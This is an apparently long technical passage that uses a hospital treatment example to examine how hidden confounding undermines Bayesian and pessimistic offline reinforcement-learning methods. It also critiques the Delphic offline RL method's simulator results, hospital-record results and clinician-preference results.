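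Pace and colleagues' claim is therefore true of the standard methods but not of Bayesian inference in general. Standard posteriors miss confounding error because they leave out the confounder, whereas the three-term formula is a Bayesian calculation that includes it.

However, a spread that comes from the prior is only as reliable as the prior. If the Bayesian assigns probability p to the severity world, the variance is 0.0225 × p(1 − p). With p = 0.01, the estimate for A is 0.6985 and the variance is about 0.00022. If the severity world is real, the squared error is about 0.022, or 99 times the variance, and more records will not correct this.

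Which treatment looks better also depends on the prior. The expected recovery rate is 0.70 − 0.15p for A and 0.50 + 0.15p for B, so the Bayesian prefers B only if p is greater than two thirds. At even odds, A looks better, by 0.625 to 0.575. The doctors' existing mix of treatments has a value of 0.60 in both worlds, so whether to switch everyone to A depends on how much risk the hospital will accept for an expected gain of 0.025.

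### Why the prior never stops mattering

Two Bayesians with different priors usually come to agree as data accumulate. Statisticians know that this can fail in *partially identified* models, where unlimited data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. The explanation starts by rewriting the unknowns as two groups, φ and λ, chosen so that the distribution of the data depends only on φ. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) takes its name for this, a *transparent parameterization*, from the statistician Gustafson. *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* (2024) writes the main condition as P(D | φ, λ) = P(D | φ), and Bayes' rule then gives

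$$P(\lambda\mid\varphi,D)=\frac{P(D\mid\varphi,\lambda)\,P(\lambda\mid\varphi)}{P(D\mid\varphi)}=P(\lambda\mid\varphi).$$

For a given φ, no data can change our prior beliefs about λ. We can learn φ from the data, but we learn about λ only what φ implies.

In the treatment example, φ consists of the recorded shares of treatments and recoveries. For λ we can take x, the proportion of the patients given B who would have recovered if they had been given A instead. No record shows this. Since the doctors gave A to half the patients, the value of giving it to everyone is

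$$0.5\times0.70+0.5x=0.35+0.5x.$$

In the severity world, x is 0.40, so the value of A is 0.55. In the coin-toss world, x is 0.70, so the value of A is 0.70. If x could be anything from 0 to 1, the value of A could be anything from 0.35 to 0.85.

A Bayesian who considers every x equally likely, whatever the recorded rates, will end up with a posterior that is uniform over that range, with a standard deviation of 0.144. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) describes an example by Moon and Schorfheide in which the limiting posterior is also uniform over an interval that does not shrink.

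Narrower priors produce narrower posteriors, but not necessarily correct ones. Suppose one analyst expects x to be about 0.40 and another about 0.70, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With unlimited records, they estimate the value of A at 0.55 and 0.70, each with a standard deviation of 0.025. Their estimates remain six standard deviations apart, and the hospital's records cannot settle the disagreement.

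Before seeing the data, an analyst might think that A could cure anywhere from none to all of the patients. The records cut this range in half. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the general pattern, in which the data locate a region and the prior determines beliefs within it. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* adds that learning φ can indirectly limit λ. For instance, if an analyst assumes that patients given B would have done no better on A than the patients who got A, then x cannot exceed the recorded rate of 0.70, and the upper end of the range for A falls from 0.85 to 0.70. This reduction depends on the assumption, which the records cannot confirm.

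Bayesian intervals also have a different meaning in these models. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, Bayesian sets of the most probable values exclude parts of the estimated range, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond it. For the analyst who considers every x equally likely, the central 95% interval for A approaches 0.3625 to 0.8375. If the true value is 0.36, this interval will miss it in almost every large sample, even though the records are compatible with it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore describes such intervals as too narrow by frequentist standards.

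One response is to estimate the range instead of the value inside it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) develops a Bayesian method for this that needs no prior on the partially identified quantity. The estimate of the range becomes more precise as data accumulate, but knowing the range may not be enough to make a decision. By the same calculation as for A, the value of giving everyone B lies between 0.25 and 0.75. This overlaps with the range for A, so without further assumptions either treatment could be better.

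## What do pessimistic methods guarantee, and which assumption does confounding break?

A *pessimistic* learner compares actions, such as two treatments, by the worst that each might plausibly do. It lowers each action's estimated value by a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest resulting value. Such methods are proven to lose little compared with the best policy, but the proofs assume that every error comes from having too few records.

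### Why a greedy learner picks lucky treatments

Suppose a hospital has an established treatment that cures 65% of patients, with records of 1,000 people who received it. The hospital has also tried ten newer treatments on two patients each, and each of these treatments really cures 40%. A greedy learner picks the treatment with the highest recorded cure rate. Each new treatment has a 16% chance of curing both its patients, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. The learner will therefore usually replace a treatment that cures 65% with one that cures 40%.

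Each recorded rate is correct on average, but picking the highest one introduces bias. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a *spurious correlation*. The same dataset determines both the errors in the estimates and the learned policy, so the policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) use the term in the same sense in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Despite its name, this is a selection effect in a finite sample rather than confounding. It would occur even if doctors chose treatments by tossing coins, and it disappears once every treatment has enough patients.

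A penalty corrects it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the recorded recovery rates of k treatments all lie within

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\xi)}{2n}}$$

of the true rates with probability at least 1 − ξ, where n is the number of patients on the treatment in question. With 11 treatments and ξ = 0.05, U is 0.055 for the established treatment and 1.23 for each new one. A perfect record on two patients then scores −0.23, while the established treatment scores about 0.59.

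Jiang and Xie give a short proof that this rule works in general. Let a* be the best treatment, â the one the learner picks, R the true recovery rate and L the lowered estimate. If the error bounds hold, then

$$R(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(\hat a) \;\ge\; L(a^*) \;\ge\; R(a^*) - 2U(a^*).$$

The middle step holds because the learner picks the treatment with the highest L. The loss is therefore at most 2U(a*), or 0.11 in the example, however little the hospital knows about the other ten treatments. The records have to cover only the policy we want to match, a requirement Jiang and Xie call *single-policy coverage*. A greedy learner, by contrast, needs good records of every policy it might choose.

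### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to a sequence of H decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their method uses the *Bellman operator*, which turns values for the next step into values for the present one:

$$(\mathbb{B}_h V)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_h + V(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h = s,\ a_h = a\,\right].$$

The learner has only an estimate of this operator, $\widehat{\mathbb{B}}_h$, obtained by regression on the records. A penalty U_h(s, a) is an *uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the possible datasets,

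$$\left|(\widehat{\mathbb{B}}_h \widehat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h \widehat V_{h+1})(s,a)\right| \le U_h(s,a)$$

for every state, action and step at once. The algorithm then works backwards from the last decision:

1. Set the value of every state after the last decision to zero.
2. At step h, estimate the value of each action from the records and the values already found for step h + 1.
3. Subtract U_h(s, a). Raise any negative result to zero, and reduce any result above H − h + 1, the largest reward still available, to that figure.
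4. Take the action with the highest result, use that result as the value of the state, and move to step h − 1.

Online methods often add a bonus for uncertainty so that the learner tries actions it knows little about and learns their value. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is this bonus with its sign flipped. An offline learner cannot correct an inflated estimate by trying the treatment, so it has to lower the estimate in advance.

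If U is an uncertainty quantifier, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by at most

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The sum follows the path that the best policy would take, so gaps in the records elsewhere do no harm. To see why, write ι_h for the amount by which the learner's value for an action falls short of the value the true operator would give, $\iota_h = \mathbb{B}_h\widehat V_{h+1} - \widehat Q_h$. Jin and colleagues prove that a policy which always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most

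$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h].$$

The selection effect enters through the first sum, because π̂ favors actions whose values are overestimated, and ι is negative for those actions. The raw estimate is off by at most U in either direction, so subtracting the penalty U keeps ι between 0 and 2U. The first sum then cannot increase the loss, so the second sum bounds it.

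The size of U depends on the problem. Jin and colleagues work it out for *linear* problems, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features φ(s, a). With K recorded trajectories, the penalty is

$$U_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^{\top}.$$

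If each feature marks one combination of state and action, the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of records of that combination at that step. The factor β grows very slowly with K, so four times as many records roughly halve the penalty. If the records cover the best policy's path well, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√K, apart from a logarithmic factor. Jin and colleagues prove that no other method could improve on this by more than factors that depend on d and H.

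### What the records must satisfy

The linear guarantee needs no assumption that the data cover every action, and Jin and colleagues head their discussion of it "Assumption-Free", in quotation marks. It does need the dataset to be *compliant* with the process in which the policy will operate. In the notation used here for imposed actions, compliance means that

$$P_{\mathcal D}\left(r_h, s_{h+1} \mid \text{all records up to } (s_h,a_h)\right) = P\left(r_h, s_{h+1} \mid s_h, do(a_h)\right).$$

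In words, the next reward and state depend on the record only through the present state and action, and their probabilities are the same as if the learner had taken that action itself. Under this assumption, doctors can choose treatments by any rule, revise the rule as they see how earlier patients fare, or even choose badly on purpose, but they cannot respond to something unrecorded that also affects the outcome.

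In the treatment example, the doctors respond to severity, and the records violate only half of the condition. Among patients who got A, the chance of recovery is 0.70 regardless of what happened to earlier patients, so the outcome depends on the record only through the treatment. That half of the condition holds. The other half fails because the chance should be 0.55. The records are fully compliant with a different process, a hospital where doctors assign treatments by coin toss and A cures 70% of patients. The theorem holds for that hospital, and A is the right choice there. Both hospitals produce the same records, so no check on the data can show which hospital the guarantee applies to.

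Other theories of offline learning make the same assumption less explicitly. Jiang and Xie, for example, specify that each recorded next state comes from the true transition probabilities. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) calls the absence of hidden confounders "orthogonal" to coverage, the problem pessimism was designed to solve.

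### What the bound becomes

The effect on the guarantee is easiest to derive for a confounder that takes a fresh value at each step. The recorded state and the imposed action then still determine the probabilities of what happens next, so the true operator 𝔹 exists. But regression on the records converges to a different operator, 𝔹^obs, which averages over the patients whom doctors chose for the action. Let b_h(s, a) be the most by which the two can differ for any values within the possible range, and let U now cover only the sampling error around 𝔹^obs. The shortfall ι then has three parts:

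$$\iota_h = \underbrace{(\mathbb{B}_h - \mathbb{B}^{\text{obs}}_h)\widehat V_{h+1}}_{\text{between } -b \text{ and } b} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{B}^{\text{obs}}_h - \widehat{\mathbb{B}}_h)\widehat V_{h+1}}_{\text{between } -U \text{ and } U} + U_h .$$

So ι lies between −b and 2U + b. (The cut-offs in step 3 of the algorithm cannot widen this range, because the true value always lies between them.) Putting these limits into Jin and colleagues' decomposition gives

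$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[b_h] + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[2U_h + b_h].$$

If there is no confounding, b is zero and this is the original guarantee. Otherwise, U still goes to zero as records accumulate, but b stays the same. The bound also again includes the sum along the learned policy's own path, which the penalty was meant to remove. A learner that seeks high estimates will tend to choose actions whose estimates are inflated by confounding, much as the greedy learner chose actions whose estimates were inflated by chance.

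In long treatments, the sums of b can be large even if the confounding is weak. If the hidden factor affects only the next state and shifts the doctors' odds by at most a factor of 1 + ε, these sums are at most of order εH², like the bound that Kausik and colleagues prove for fitted Q-evaluation.

The derivation fails when a confounder persists from step to step, because the recorded state no longer determines what happens next and there is no single operator to compare with. Pessimism can then increase the error. In Kausik and colleagues' example of a persistent hidden state, fitted Q-evaluation already greatly underestimates a good policy, so any method that gives a still lower estimate, for example by subtracting a penalty, is further from the truth.

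### The treatment example at every sample size

Suppose equal numbers of patients got A and B, and exactly 70% of those on A and 50% of those on B recovered. The table uses the Hoeffding penalty with k = 2 and ξ = 0.05. Its last column shows the most the learner could lose if there were no confounding.

| Patients on each treatment | Penalty U | A, lowered | B, lowered | Guaranteed limit on loss, 2U |
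|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.653 | 0.453 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.685 | 0.485 | 0.030 |

The penalties are equal, so they cancel, and the learner picks A in every row. The true cure rate is 55% for A and 65% for B, so the learner loses 0.10 each time. With 1,000 patients on each treatment, this loss already exceeds the limit the theorem would guarantee.

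The bound with b allows for this loss, but it is loose. With unlimited records, it is 0.15 for A plus 0.15 for B, or 0.30. The exact decomposition also includes the estimate for B minus the estimate for A, which the bound drops. That term is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, which brings the total to 0.10.

Confounding does not always cause a loss. If the doctors had given B mainly to the mild cases, in the same proportions, the recorded recovery rates would be 40% for A and 80% for B. Both would be wrong by 15 percentage points, but the learner would correctly choose B.

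Unequal numbers of records can also lead to the right choice by accident. Say the hospital has 10,000 records for B but has lost all except 20 for A, again with a recorded recovery rate of 70%. The penalty for A is then 0.33, which lowers its value to 0.37, so the learner picks B. If the hospital then finds 28 more records for A with the same recovery rate, the extra data make the learner switch to A, the worse treatment.

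If a learner knew b, it could add b to the penalty. With unlimited records, the lowered values would be 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B. Both are valid lower bounds, so the guarantee would hold again, but the learner would still wrongly pick A. The larger penalty is useful, however, because it shows that A's guaranteed cure rate is only 55%. The doctors already cure 60% of their patients, so a cautious hospital would leave the decision with them.

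### Ensemble penalties

For neural networks there is usually no formula for U, so practical methods use a rough estimate. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains several models of state changes and rewards, then trains a policy inside them, subtracting a penalty from every reward. Its theorem assumes the penalty is *admissible*, meaning at least as large as the distance between the learned and true transition probabilities. The learned policy's return is then at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total weighted penalty. Yu and colleagues infer that the learned policy should roughly match or beat the behaviour policy, because the models ought to be accurate on their training data.

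This inference fails in the treatment example, where always giving A cures 55% of patients and the doctors cure 60%. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that models fitted in the usual way inherit the confounding. An admissible penalty would therefore have to cover the confounding error as well as the sampling error.

In practice, MOPO's penalty is the largest standard deviation of the noise that any model in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues intend it to capture both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and say that it has no theoretical guarantee. It does not vanish with more records, but it measures noise, not confounding error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the recorded standard deviation is 0.46 for A and 0.50 for B, so subtracting it at full weight would widen A's lead from 0.20 to 0.24. If the hospital imposed the treatments, A would have the noisier outcomes, so confounding has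 reversed the order of the penalties here.

Other methods penalise disagreement between models. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method, developed at the same time as MOPO, whose penalty is the largest difference between any two models' predictions. Deng and colleagues use the standard deviation across several value networks. They define the error they guard against as one that goes to zero as the learner learns more about a state and action. Confounding error does not fit that definition, because it remains even with many records of both treatments, when the networks agree about both and the penalty disappears.

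### Lower values for unusual actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating uncertainty. They add a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the learned policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the data. If a table stores the values, each update gives

$$\widehat Q(s,a) = \text{estimate from the records} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

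The penalty is positive for actions that the policy takes more often than the doctors did, and negative for actions it takes less often. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the resulting estimate of the policy's value is below its true value with high probability.

In the treatment example, the method's policy falls between the doctors' even split and giving everyone A, whatever the value of α. With α = 0.5, the two treatments have the same penalised value, 0.60, when the policy gives A to 60% of patients. That policy actually cures 59% of patients, only slightly fewer than the doctors do. With α at 0.1 or below, A's penalised value is at least as high as B's even when everyone gets A.

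Kumar and colleagues assume that the error of the estimated Bellman operator shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and conclude that an extremely small α is enough with unlimited data. A hospital following this theory would lower α as its records accumulated. Under confounding, it would then move from nearly copying the doctors to giving everyone A. The estimated value of that policy is 0.70 − α, which is a true lower bound only if α is at least 0.15, however many records there are. Juliani and colleagues also found that values learned by this method did not work well for a simulated robot whose recorded actions depended on a joint angle hidden from the learner.

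### Staying close to the data, and imitation

Another family of methods limits how far the new policy can depart from the behaviour policy. These methods were designed to address coverage, but they also give some protection against confounding. A policy that gives A to a share p of patients has a true cure rate of 0.65 − 0.10p, while the estimate from the records is 0.50 + 0.20p. The two are equal at the doctors' own share, p = 0.5, and the gap between them grows steadily as p moves away from it. If a method can raise p by at most 0.1, its true cure rate can fall at most 0.01 below the doctors'.

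The extreme case is to imitate the doctors and not try to improve on them. An imitator that gives A to half its patients at random cures 60%, exactly as the doctors do, even though it cannot see who is severely ill. This depends on a feature of the example, which is that B is better by the same amount in mild and severe cases. Let m_A(z) and m_B(z) be the recovery rates for patients of severity z. Taking covariances over the whole mixture of patients,

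$$\text{error in the record for } A = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(\pi_b(A\mid z),\, m_A(z)\right)}{\pi_b(A)},$$

$$\text{doctors' value} - \text{imitator's value} = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\pi_b(A\mid z),\, m_A(z)-m_B(z)\right).$$

The first quantity is 0.075/0.5 = 0.15, because patients who get A tend to be those who would do well on it. The second is zero, because the difference between the treatments is always −0.1. Confounding error arises when the hidden factor affects how patients fare, but imitation loses value only when doctors use that factor to match patients to the treatment that suits them.

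Suppose instead that A cures 90% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, while B cures 60% and 50%, and the doctors choose as before. They cure 64% of their patients because they usually give each kind of patient the better drug. Every policy without access to severity cures 55%, including one that imitates the doctors and one that gives everyone A. For the policy that gives everyone A, the estimate from the records is 76%.

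*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) points out that copying an expert can work poorly when the expert saw something the imitator does not, even if the expert acted optimally. Its example is drone footage of traffic that does not show the tail light of the car in front. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) reports a theorem by Zhang and co-authors that imitation is always possible if the imitator and the expert have the same observations.

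So imitation is the safer choice when doctors do reasonably well and their hidden information is mostly about how ill a patient is. It is less safe when that information is about which drug suits the patient. The records alone cannot show which case applies, but clinicians may well know. Either way, imitation cannot reveal that B is better for everyone.

### Pessimistic methods of 2026

Recent methods refine the penalty, but most keep the same assumption. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adjusts how conservatively it values each state. It divides the disagreement among value networks by a typical one-step prediction error on records set aside from the same dataset. It values a state more conservatively when this ratio is high and gives more weight to the best recorded results when the ratio is low. Upadhyay reports an average score of 85.2 on nine simulated robot-walking tasks, compared with 81.6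 for the method *UNIQ* builds on.

At a hospital with many records of both treatments, the networks would agree, but prediction error would remain because individual recoveries are partly random. The ratio would therefore approach zero, and UNIQ would be at its least cautious. Calibrating on the held-out records would not help, because they are confounded in the same way. Upadhyay also uses those records to set the strength of a further penalty. Even without confounding, this setting matters a great deal. The same penalty strength scored 77.4 on a walking task and 13.7 on a hopping task.

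The good benchmark results of such methods don't show how well they handle confounding. MOPO and UNIQ were both tested on D4RL, a collection of datasets that mostly come from programs controlling simulated robots. In the walking and hopping tasks, those programs acted on the same state that the learner later sees in the records, so the datasets for these tasks are compliant by construction.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its assumption explicitly. Its proof divides state-action pairs into those near the data and those far from it. Far from the data, the penalty is the largest value possible, which is safe whatever the truth. Near the data, the proof assumes that a multiple of the estimated uncertainty bounds the error in the Bellman operator, and then derives the familiar limit of twice the total penalty. Both treatments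 in our example are near the data, so the largest penalty never applies to them and the guarantee depends on the near-data assumption, which confounding makes false.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) take a different approach in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. Their method first removes the confounding with extra variables, such as an *instrument*, which influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. It can combine such information from several datasets, for instance from different hospitals. It then builds a confidence set for the corrected values and chooses the policy whose worst value within that set is highest.

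The extra variables are meant to make b zero in the bound above, and the penalty deals only with U. Liao and colleagues therefore call pessimism a "downstream mechanism" for handling statistical uncertainty. For single decisions and simple linear models, they recover the usual rate, in which the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N records. This result depends on assumptions about which variables influence which, and on *completeness* conditions, which roughly require the extra variables to carry enough information about what is hidden. If these assumptions are wrong, b is not zero, and the confidence set will narrow around the wrong value as records accumulate.

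## Can disagreement between rival causal models supply the missing penalty?

An ensemble's models agree under confounding because they all estimate the same recorded outcome. Models that each assume a different hidden confounder can all fit the records and still disagree about a new policy. Pace and colleagues turn this disagreement into a penalty in a method they call Delphic offline reinforcement learning. It did well in their experiments, but nobody knows how many of the explanations that fit the records its models cover. In the treatment example, it still picks the worse treatment.

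### Fitting the rival models

Each model has three parts, which the program trains together:

1. An *encoder* reads a patient's whole trajectory τ and returns a probability distribution ν_w(z | τ) over a hidden factor z.
2. A model of the doctors, π_{b,w}(a | s, z), predicts the recorded treatment from the state and z.
3. A value model predicts G, the patient's total later reward under the doctors' care, from the state, the treatment and z.

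The records contain no values of z, so the program has to invent a factor that explains them. It draws z from the encoder's distribution and adjusts all three parts to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z) + c\,\log P_w(G\mid s,a,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\nu_w(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first two terms reward accurate predictions of treatments and outcomes. The last term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior p(z), and the constants c and β set the weights. If certain patients keep getting one drug and doing badly, the model fits better when z separates them from the rest.

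Pace and colleagues produced different worlds by randomly varying the number of dimensions of z (from 1 to 16) and its prior variance in each dimension (1, 0.1 or 0.01). They used 10 worlds for a simulator and 15 for hospital records, and fitted each world to five bootstrap resamples. The spread between resamples within a world estimates epistemic uncertainty. Averaging each world's resamples leaves the differences between worlds.

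### From disagreement to a penalty

The program then estimates the value of the new policy π in every world, and the variance of these values is the delphic uncertainty. The method is built on conservative Q-learning, which already lowers the values of unusual actions. Each update now aims at

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) = \lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_w\big(Q^{\pi}_w(s,a)\big),$$

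where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty in one state also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead there.

Pace and colleagues write that their method has the performance guarantees of earlier pessimistic methods. Those guarantees require a penalty at least as large as the error, and fitting the models does not ensure this. The penalty is also λ times a variance, which is in squared units. If the severity and coin-toss worlds are equally likely, the variance for A is 0.005625, so λ would have to be about 27 to cover an error of 0.15. Pace and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 1.

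The published formula for the value in each world is also odd:

$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z)}\,Q^{\pi_b}_w(s,a,z)\right].$$

The ratio is an importance weight, which makes sense when averaging over the treatments that doctors chose, but here the treatment is already fixed. For a policy of always giving A, the formula yields 0.5 × (0.8/0.8 + 0.3/0.2) = 1.25 in the severity world, where the true value is 0.55, and 1.4 in the coin-toss world, where the true value is 0.70. For B, which this policy never gives, it yields zero in both worlds, so B gets no penalty. The paper also mentions promising results from a version without the ratio. That version would give the right values in this example.

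### Results in a sepsis simulator

Each simulated patient has four recorded measurements (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. A fifth of the patients have diabetes. The program that generated the records had access to this diagnosis, but the learner did not. The program followed the best policy but took a random action 10% of the time. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and −1 if the patient dies.

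Pace and colleagues first checked how the three uncertainty estimates respond to changes in the data. The epistemic estimate fell most as they added trajectories, and the aleatoric estimate rose most as they added noise to the rewards. The delphic estimate rose most as confounding grew stronger, and more data did not reduce it. Vasopressors are the only treatment in this simulator whose effect depends on diabetes. Delphic uncertainty was highest when they were given alone, but lower when they were combined with other treatments.

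Delphic uncertainty can respond to confounding strength in the simulation, even though it must be the same for the severity and coin-toss hospitals, whose records are identical. In the simulation, diabetes lasts for the whole stay, up to 20 steps. If diabetics get different treatment throughout, the trajectories fall into two patterns that the encoder can detect. These patterns suggest confounding but don't prove it, because doctors with different habits could also produce them. Records with one decision per patient don't contain such patterns.

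The team then compared policies at Γ = 46. The scores run from 0 to 100, with 95% intervals over ten training runs.

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Online learning, which can try treatments | 67.8 ± 1.1 |
| **Delphic method, penalty in the target** | **54.9 ± 4.6** |
| Delphic method, less weight on uncertain records | 44.7 ± 4.2 |
| Imitation, less weight on uncertain records | 39.6 ± 4.1 |
| Imitation | 38.5 ± 4.5 |
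| Delphic method, only worlds that satisfy Γ = 46 | 32.7 ± 4.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 ± 3.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning with patient history | 26.9 ± 3.1 |
| Delphic method, ban on uncertain actions | 24.6 ± 3.4 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, which avoids rare actions | 18.5 ± 2.4 |
| Delphic method, lowest value in any fitted world | 18.1 ± 2.0 |

The penalty closed about 65% of the gap in scores between conservative Q-learning and online learning. These scores are the best evidence for the method because the team measured them by running each policy in the simulator, so hidden confounding could not distort them.

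Most of the other ways of using delphic uncertainty did worse. Banning uncertain actions and planning for the worst of the fitted causal models both scored below ordinary conservative Q-learning, and Pace and colleagues consider them too pessimistic. Subtracting the penalty from a learned simulator's rewards never produced a policy that beat a random one.

The most puzzling failure is the version restricted to worlds that satisfy Γ = 46, the simulator's actual confounding strength. The restriction should have made the set of worlds more realistic, but it excluded eight of the ten models, and the method then did hardly better than conservative Q-learning. Pace and colleagues attribute this to a poorer estimate of delphic uncertainty, which is plausible because a variance calculated from two models is very noisy. The exclusions also mean that most of the worlds behind the successful penalty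 assumed stronger confounding than the simulator had.

The size of the penalty is also hard to explain. In the paper's plots, average delphic uncertainty in the simulator is about 0.001 or less. Even with λ at its highest setting of 1, twenty such penalties total at most about 0.02, on a scale where recovery and death differ by 2. The paper does not mention any rescaling. Perhaps a few states had much larger penalties, or small differences were enough to change the choice of treatment. Comparing the method with an arbitrary penalty of the same size would show whether it works because it detects confounding.

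### Results on hospital records

The second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays at Bern University Hospital. Each hour, the policy decides whether to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. An hour without circulatory failure earns a reward of 1 (2 if the patient has just recovered from it), and an hour with it earns −1. To create confounders they could later check, the team removed up to 14 variables from the records, including age, weight and diagnoses. These are some of the results:

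| Hidden variables | Γ | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The Delphic method scored an average of 3.3 points more than conservative Q-learning across the seven settings with Γ above 10, and 0.3 points more across the eight with Γ between 1 and 10. We would expect roughly this pattern from a penalty that helps against strong confounding and does little harm otherwise.

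Nobody tried these policies on patients, so the scores come from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's value from records of decisions made under another policy. The team used a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines a value model with importance weights. For a single decision, it averages

$$Q(s,\pi(s),z) + \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s,z)}\big(r - Q(s,a,z)\big)$$

over the records. The first term is the predicted outcome of the treatment that the policy would choose. The second corrects the prediction using patients who actually got that treatment. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the value model or the model of the doctors is right.

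Pace and colleagues had to put the hidden variables z back for this evaluation. In the treatment example, the estimator gives the correct value of 0.55 for A if it includes severity. Without severity, the value model predicts 0.70, and the estimate stays there because the model's errors on the recorded patients average zero. Double robustness doesn't correct this, because both models leave out severity.

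Restoring 14 variables does not remove every confounder. Doctors also use information that was never in the database, which Pace and colleagues acknowledge but ignore because they cannot evaluate its effect. They also left some other treatments, such as vasodilators and blood products, out of the state. The intervals, about one point either way, reflect differences between training runs, not the limited number of test patients.

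Rhee's stroke study gives another reason to be cautious about small gains. When the outcome was disability after a year, the learned policy's apparent advantage over the physicians fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004 after Rhee corrected the reward for baseline prognosis. The intensive-care reward also depends partly on how ill patients were at the start, though the evaluation could account for more than 200 recorded variables.

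### What the clinicians preferred

Six clinicians from Switzerland and the United Kingdom also judged 45 synthetic cases in which the methods recommended different treatments. They saw 12 measurements per patient and, in some cases, extra information such as age. They chose between a treatment recommended by imitation and one recommended by either the Delphic method or conservative Q-learning, without knowing which was which.

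With all 14 variables hidden, they preferred the Delphic method to imitation about 58% of the time and conservative Q-learning to imitation about 41% of the time. With nothing hidden, they preferred imitation to both.

The clinicians agreed with each other only 66% of the time on average. The cases covered five levels of hidden information, and if each level had nine cases, the 58% rests on 54 judgements and has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points. At the highest level the clinicians could not see the hidden variables either, and one commented that missing information would make them treat more conservatively. Their preferences may therefore show that the Delphic policy is cautious in a way doctors recognise, but not that patients treated under it would do better.

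### Was the penalty strength tuned on confounded evidence?

Pace and colleagues chose λ by running fitted Q-evaluation on records held out from training. They do not say whether this evaluation included the hidden variables. If it did not, it would favour policies that exploit the confounding.

In the treatment example, an evaluation that doesn't account for severity would rate giving everyone A above the doctors' even split, although giving everyone A is worse. If a strong penalty kept the policy near the even split and a weak penalty allowed it to give everyone A, the evaluation would select the weak penalty.

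*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found this kind of failure in a test with a hidden confounder. Standard off-policy estimates were almost uncorrelated with the policies' true performance. Estimates that used a noisy stand-in for the confounder were positively correlated with it and had about half the error.

If the tuning used the hidden variables, the method benefited from information that a real hospital could not provide. Otherwise, the simulator result is more impressive, because the method did well despite a biased choice of λ. The team tuned the other methods in the same way, so conservative Q-learning may also have had a poor setting.

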